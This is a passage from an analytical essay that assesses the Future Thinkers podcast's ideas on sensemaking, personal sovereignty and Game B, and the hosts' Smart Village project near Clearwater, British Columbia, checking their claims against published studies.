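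Published studies support a milder claim. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), John Ioannidis looked at 45 famous studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted 16% of them, found weaker effects for another 16%, and confirmed 44%. The rest remained largely unchallenged. Vinay Prasad and colleagues got closer to Schmachtenberger's figure in *A Decade of Reversal* (2013). They found 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established medical practice, and 40% of these reported evidence against it. But by publishing that evidence, the journal was helping to correct doctors' mistakes, which is a sign of sensemaking at work.

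Even if half of all findings were wrong, journals would be far better than tea leaves. Suppose one new treatment in ten works, and half of the treatments a journal reports as effective really are. Reading the journal would raise your confidence in a reported treatment from 10% to 50%, while reading tea leaves would leave it at 10%. Schmachtenberger's argument about money was stronger. A company that cannot patent a herb has little reason to pay for a trial of it, so nobody may ever find out whether it works.

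### Sovereignty as a remedy

Greenhall, who now goes by Jordan Hall, looked for the solution in people's minds. He told Future Thinkers in FTP047 that humanity had too much power and too little wisdom. People used to learn one model of the world and live by it, with a crisis once or twice in a lifetime, he said, but now the world changes faster than they can rebuild their models. He wanted a collective intelligence in which each person would perceive their own part clearly and report it honestly, without trying to understand everything. Groups of people and machines would form around a problem and then break up.

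Greenhall's favourite example was a Minecraft project started by his school-age daughter. She recruited seven people within two days, played with them for most of three months and then, in about a week, built something astounding with them, without a leader or a plan. However, the players had chosen to work together and had little to fight over. Greenhall thought the scientists of the Santa Fe Institute, who had been trying to think across disciplines since the 1980s, were better at it than most people but still not very good.

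Gilliland and Ivanova turned such ideas into advice in *Self Sovereignty with Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova* (FTP064). Gilliland defined sovereignty as being "the exclusive controller" of your own mind and life, and Ivanova added the ability to make sense of what is happening and choose accordingly. Gilliland traced his interest in sovereignty to the panic he felt as a child when his brother and a friend rolled him up in a carpet, and later to people who told him to drill for oil. He recommended asking whether each belief is true, committing to no belief system absolutely, and meditating twice a day. He also suggested a decentralised, AI-based voting system but did not say how it would work.

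Ivanova suggested an exercise from the writer Robert Anton Wilson in which liberals read only the most conservative media for a month. She hoped people would see that taking sides is stupid. Gilliland loved the exercise but thought they would more likely "learn how to better destroy their enemy", and that this would still benefit them.

Researchers have tried similar things, with mixed results. For *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted the other side's messages, and the Republicans became more conservative. For *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2022), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learnt new facts and softened some of their views, but the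 effects largely faded once they went back to Fox. The exercise can evidently work, but people may have to keep doing it.

The hosts tried to connect the individual to the group in Future Thinkers' *The Memetic War And Collective Intelligence* (FTP087, 2019), recorded after they spoke at a governance event in Berlin. According to Future Thinkers' notes, they argued that ideologies corrupt personal sovereignty and discussed an "omni-thrive" system that would help each of its parts thrive. Their reading list included a paper by Peter Limberg and Conor Barnes on "memetic tribes". The paper, which Second Renaissance reproduces, uses the term for groups that try to impose their own map of reality on others. The hosts seem to hope that people who think for themselves will leave such tribes and cooperate more honestly.

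Jamie Wheal, who studies peak performance, discussed the emotional side of sensemaking in FTP100, which Future Thinkers (2019) released on 8 July. According to Future Thinkers' notes, he says that our ability to diagnose the world depends on how well we understand complexity, on our biases and on our "ability to digest grief". Someone who cannot bear bad news may fail to see it, even with good data. Wheal also warned that people tend to commercialise powerful tools for personal change. The hosts had started selling a sovereignty course only weeks before, and Future Thinkers' *A Course In Personal Evolution Part 1* tells executives and entrepreneurs, among others, that sovereignty "can work wonders for your life".

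Greenhall, Schmachtenberger and Wheal agree on a lot, but they did not develop their views independently, so a listener who heard the same diagnosis from several guests was mostly hearing one school of thought. All three appear together in Rebel Wisdom's *Making Sense of Sensemaking*, and Greenhall said in FTP047 that he and Schmachtenberger chose some of their vocabulary together.

None of this advice changes the payoffs. In the example above, a calm leader who perceived the situation perfectly would still see an advantage in building. Personal practice could help where the obstacle is distrust, and it might lead voters to demand inspections. But the hosts' advice also partly discouraged relying on inspectors, since Future Thinkers' *Becoming More Adaptive* (FTP067) recommends self-sovereignty "instead of offloading responsibility to external entities". Rushkoff, in *What's a Meta For?*,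 complains that people who keep their eyes on Game B or some other great shift "can stop worrying about conditions on the ground".

Schmachtenberger himself gave two reasons to doubt that individual practice is enough. He said in FTP046 that people with intact empathy struggle to rise in the present economy, because success requires them to excuse harm to others. If so, the people whom such training improves most are the least likely to end up in charge. In 2018, Gilliland asked him how to change people's sense of being separate from the world. He said he could tell listeners to spend more time in nature, but they would either not do it or do it once and go back to their busy lives. The only thing he expected to work reliably was going to live among people who already lived differently.

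## Game B and the Smart Village

Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall hoped to create places where people already live differently, and eventually to build a civilisation out of them. They call this project Game B and today's competitive order Game A.

### How the first group broke up

Rutt was a senior technology executive in 1994 when he began to think that the system he worked in gave most people a poor life. He later ran the internet company Network Solutions, which he sold in 2000, and then joined the Santa Fe Institute, where he got to know Hall. As they recall in Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt wrote 64 pages of ideas in 2012 and sent them to Hall first. That September, eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to start a political party, though they knew nothing about parties.

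The Emancipation Party launched at the end of 2012 with 25 or 30 core members. Its proposed reforms included a basic income, a new monetary system and an end to the war on drugs. Hall originally sketched Game B on a whiteboard as a ramp leading people into the party. Most of the group gradually lost interest in the party because they came to think new laws would do little unless people also changed how they lived together.

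The group, which had at most about a hundred members, then fell out and ended, Rutt said, in "rancor and argument". He told everyone to go into "spore mode", like a fern whose spores can lie in the ground for decades until conditions are right. Hall, Schmachtenberger and another colleague, Forrest Landry, kept developing the ideas. By the time Hall discussed Game B on The Jim Rutt Show, about six years after the early meetings, people he had never spoken to were organising discussions of it online.

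This history is awkward for a movement that wants to end rivalry, because a hundred volunteers with similar goals are about as easy to govern as any group could be. Rutt admitted the irony and explained that they had never discussed governance because they supposed it would emerge by itself. That is a fair excuse for a first attempt, but Game B's central claim is that people can cooperate on a large scale without rivalry, and its first small group failed to do so.

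### The plan

Future Thinkers (2020) released FTP133, the second Rutt interview, on 8 December. In their notes to the episode, the hosts describe Game B as a new "civilization-level social operating system" for at least hundreds of millions of people. It would organise itself from below, spread power through networks, stay stable while evolving, and help people and other living things flourish.

In Team Human's *An Invitation to Game B*, Rutt said that competition for status through possessions holds Game A together. One change he wanted was for people to gain status through conviviality, or being good company, instead. People would still compete, since not everyone can be the most popular person in the village, but trying to be good company benefits their neighbours in a way that competing over cars doesn't.

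In FTP105, his first interview on the podcast, Rutt talked about society in terms of "attractors", states that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The marble rolls back after a small nudge, and only a push over the rim into another bowl moves it for good. According to the notes from Future Thinkers, Rutt was looking for a "fifth attractor", a new social system, and also discussed how to recover if failures cascade through the present one. The analogy helps to explain why a list of reforms might change little, but it isn't evidence that another stable social system exists.

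Rutt's plan for reaching Game B relies on small communities. His 2020 essay, *A Journey to GameB*, sets out practical steps, each meant to be small enough for people to take. It calls the present stage PreB, because no group yet lives a whole Game B life. The next stage, ProtoB, begins when a coherent group tries to. Rutt wanted communities of roughly Dunbar's number, about 150, the supposed limit on how many stable relationships one person can maintain. These would then join into larger communities. In FTP133, he argued that the communities should be designed around families with small children, and that the plan should allow for some of them to fail.

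Rutt and the hosts also discussed liquid democracy as a way to improve the current system. In a liquid democracy, you can vote on each question yourself or give your vote to someone you trust, who can pass it on. You can take it back at any time. This lets busy people have a say without studying everything.

The notes from Future Thinkers mention unspecified "potential problems". One is that delegating votes can make a group less accurate. Suppose eight people are each right 60% of the time and a ninth is right 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently and vote separately, the majority is right about 76% of the time. If the other eight all delegate to the ninth, the group is right only 70% of the time, even though each of them chose someone better informed.

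A few delegates can also gain much of the power. Christoph Carl Kling and colleagues studied the German Pirate Party's system in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015). They found that some members had gathered enough votes to be very powerful, but that these members often voted with the majority. In an essay that the hosts link to, Rutt proposed paying the delegates. Pay would give them time to study the issues, but also a reason to compete for votes, and Schmachtenberger wanted a good society to do without that sort of incentive.

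### Vague, fragile and slow?

People have complained for years that they can't tell what Game B is. In a comment under Rowson's *howdy on the other side*, a friend of Rutt's remembers guests at a roast asking, "What the hell even is GameB, man?" Hall has given several answers. On The Jim Rutt Show, he called it "a meta-protocol for hyper-collaboration" and said that everyone is already playing it, though perhaps at level zero.

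Hall defends this in the Denizen interview by arguing that definitions mislead people who want to be done with thinking. He compared the Game B wiki, which outsiders wrote, to a cluster of stars that a sailor steers by. Rutt thought a loose definition was good at this stage because they were still exploring. A loose definition is reasonable for people choosing what to try, but if everyone is already playing Game B, it's hard to say what would count as its failure. The ProtoB plan is a better answer because anyone can check whether a community pays its bills and its members stay.

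Cooperative groups may also lose to competitive ones. Andrew Bard Schmookler argued in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) that a tribe facing a conqueror can be destroyed, be absorbed, flee or arm itself, and that the ways of power spread in all four cases. Schmachtenberger makes much the same point in his history of war, so the founders can't easily dismiss the argument.

A ProtoB community does have an easier start than Schmookler's tribes, because it lives inside a state that protects it from invaders. It is more likely to fail because its members leave or its money runs out than because it is invaded. Richard Sosis's *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000) compared 200 communes founded in nineteenth-century America. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. Rutt seems to have seen the problem. *Jim Rutt*,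 Life Itself's summary of a long interview, mentions the "willing to die" spirit that he thought Game B values would need to take root, though it is not obvious where a community of freelancers would get it.

Rutt's favourite example, the Israeli kibbutz, is more encouraging, because kibbutzim have lasted more than a century in a market economy. He said they began with weekly meetings of everyone, found it ridiculous for a hundred people to debate sewer repairs, and handed such jobs to committees that the general meeting could overrule. But kibbutzim survived partly by becoming more like the society around them, and most have brought in unequal pay since their debt crisis in the 1980s.

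The most important objection for AI is that a village that doesn't train powerful AI does not stop others from training it. Hall said that AI researchers at Google knew they were in an arms race and felt they had to keep going. Rutt added that people cut corners on safety for fear that China would build powerful AI first.

The founders could reply that Game B is meant to grow until it replaces Game A. Growing from 50 people to 300 million takes between 22 and 23 doublings. Doubling every two years would be remarkable for a movement that has to buy land and build houses, and it would still take about 45 years to reach 300 million. AI developers and governments will make many dangerous decisions before then.

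A more promising reply is that villages can be used for experiments. If a small community found a better way to settle disputes or catch cheats, companies and states might copy it long before most people lived in villages. I think this is the best case for the approach, but it works only if somebody runs the experiments and publishes the results.

### Can a token protect a tree?

Gilliland raised a different way to change incentives, through the market. In FTP046 he asked Schmachtenberger about a suggestion from an earlier guest, Vince Meens, to create a token for each useful thing a living tree does that nobody pays for, such as producing oxygen. People could then try to earn those tokens as they now try to earn money, and a standing tree might be worth more than its timber.

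"I don't think so," Schmachtenberger replied in the Future Thinkers transcript. He said air is worth nothing on the market and gold is worth a lot because everyone has air, so it gives nobody an advantage. Someone who cuts down a tree gets the money and loses no measurable oxygen, but if seven billion people do the same, everyone dies. He didn't think tokens would fix this. As long as people have separate balance sheets, each will try to get more tokens than the others, and those who start with more will find it easier to get more. But he allowed that tokens could help in a transition, since a group could design a currency with better rules than a central bank's.

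He dismissed the idea too quickly. Competing for tokens is harmless, or even useful, if the only way to earn them is to keep trees standing. For *Cash for Carbon* (2017), Seema Jayachandran and colleagues offered forest owners in 60 Ugandan villages money not to cut down their trees. The owners all had separate balance sheets, yet over two years tree cover fell by about 4% in those villages, compared with 9% in villages without the offer.

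But a token for oxygen is worth something only if people want to buy it or a government makes them, and creating the token doesn't ensure either. People would also learn to game whatever it measured, perhaps by planting fast-growing trees where an old forest had stood. Gilliland's several tokens would describe a tree better than one price does, but still incompletely.

On 1 June 2021, Gilliland and Ivanova released the SEED, an NFT that served as a collectible picture, a badge and a membership card for their village project. Sales would help pay to regrow logged forest, and they promised to plant a tree or other plant for every token sold. Future Thinkers offered 1,000 bronze tokens, 100 silver, ten gold and one diamond. Buyers could later "plant" a token to turn it into a picture of a random species, some rarer than others.

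This was much simpler than the scheme Gilliland had asked about. The SEED put no price on oxygen or soil, and its resale value depended on scarcity, like that of Schmachtenberger's gold. It worked more like a donation that came with a gift. That fits the transitional role he had allowed for, but it did not test whether markets can protect a forest.

### Two properties

In late 2020 Gilliland and Ivanova planned to start the village at a different site, 107 acres they intended to buy at Meadow Creek in the Kootenays, a mountainous region of south-eastern British Columbia. They described the plan in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018*. By then they had joined an incubator for ProtoB communities that Rutt was helping to run. About 60% of the land was a working organic farm, and much of the rest had no zoning, so they could try out domes, shipping containers and hempcrete, a building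 material made from hemp.

They would start with no more than 12 residents and grow to no more than 50 adults. Newcomers would stay for a trial period, and Gilliland liked the advice to make it a full year, because people "drop the mask" after a while. Everyone would meet regularly to plan the work and air grievances. He didn't want to write a constitution in advance, but more formal rules could come later.

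Most residents would earn their living online at first, to keep disputes about money separate from other disputes. Rutt objected that this would select for a fairly elite group. Gilliland thought there were far more such people than most of us suppose, and Ivanova suggested that others could work in return for room and board. Rutt's objection still seems right for a project meant to lead to a society for hundreds of millions of people.

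They wanted to raise two million Canadian dollars, much of it in loans of $50,000 to $100,000. The loans would pay 3% interest a year, with repayments starting after five years and no fixed end date. Rutt told them this was not very attractive to investors. He also estimated that buildings would cost at least $100,000 per adult, or $5 million for 50 people, which is two and a half times what they were trying to raise.

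The purchase fell through. In Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Update* (2021), written that February, the hosts explained that they had found the money but backed out to protect their investors because the asking price was too far above the appraisal. They then looked beyond the Kootenays, and on 28 April Future Thinkers (2021) announced the 400-acre property near Clearwater. It already had a recreational vehicle (RV) camp with 80 places to stay, a private lake and a golf course. The hosts still needed $650,000.

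Ivanova and Gilliland give different dates for the purchase. In *What is Future Thinkers?*, they say that they crowdfunded it in 2020. That must be a mistake, perhaps because they first raised money in late 2020, for Meadow Creek. They were still looking for land in February 2021. Future Thinkers' press release *First Ever NFT Launches to Fund Smart Village and Regenerative ‘Living Lab’* gives 18 June as the date for completing the purchase, and their later recap also puts it in June 2021. The campaign page shows that they reached their $2 million goal with $830,000 "raised" and $1,170,000 "financed", which presumably means borrowed.

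### What came of it

More than 3,000 people visited in the first two months. Gilliland and Ivanova took this as a sign of great interest in the land and the project, but many of the visitors had probably come to camp or play golf. It was summer, and the two had just bought an established campsite. Hipcamp's *Wells Gray Golf & RV Resort*, a booking page for the resort they had linked to when they announced the start of the project, dates the business to 1998.

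The hosts made a video about their first year called *Hard Lessons From The First Year at The Village*. In their written recap, they list what they had to learn, including how to deal with wild animals, repair heavy machinery, mend sewers and water lines, and install satellite internet. Anyone planning a village should expect to need these skills, but they are lessons about running a rural property, and a new owner with no interest in Game B would have had to learn most of them too.

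In June 2026 the place was still a campsite, golf course and RV resort. On their page for the land, Future Thinkers were looking for investors in camping domes, a food truck, a drinks cart and a mobile sauna. They had closed the programme that let people work in exchange for a stay. They were also asking lenders to help with "debt restructuring", possibly because repayments on the 2021 loans were due to begin that month, if the loans had the terms Gilliland described to Rutt.

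The hosts set out to run a "living lab" as well as a resort. Future Thinkers' *SMART VILLAGE* page promises to test prototypes in building, farming, business and governance, and to produce templates that other communities could use. Gilliland told Rutt that being able to copy the village elsewhere was probably the most important thing. By that standard, there is little to show so far. The hosts have upgraded infrastructure and planned gardens, and Hipcamp lists a 14-foot dome that they may have added. They seem to have published no count of the trees they planted, no comparison of building methods and no account of a governance experiment. No post title in Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Updates* suggests a test result. The hosts promised token holders an early look at what they learnt, so some findings may have stayed in a private group, but they also promised to release them to everyone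 afterwards.

They said from the start that the village would take ten years or more, and only five had passed. They had also bought a business that needed constant repairs, and they were raising two small children. A community that has to repay lenders must earn money before it can experiment, and golf and camping bring in income sooner than a new form of governance does.

Gilliland did have a good experiment in mind. He told Rutt that he wanted several clusters of homes on the same land: one highly communal, one where people lived mostly separately, and one in between. But the clusters would have been too small to show much. With 50 adults, each would have had about 17. If 20% of one cluster and 40% of another left within a year, that would be three or four people compared with about seven, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Several villages keeping the same records could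 learn much more, and Gilliland has long wanted a network of villages. The Clearwater site could start by publishing its own records, including whatever went wrong.
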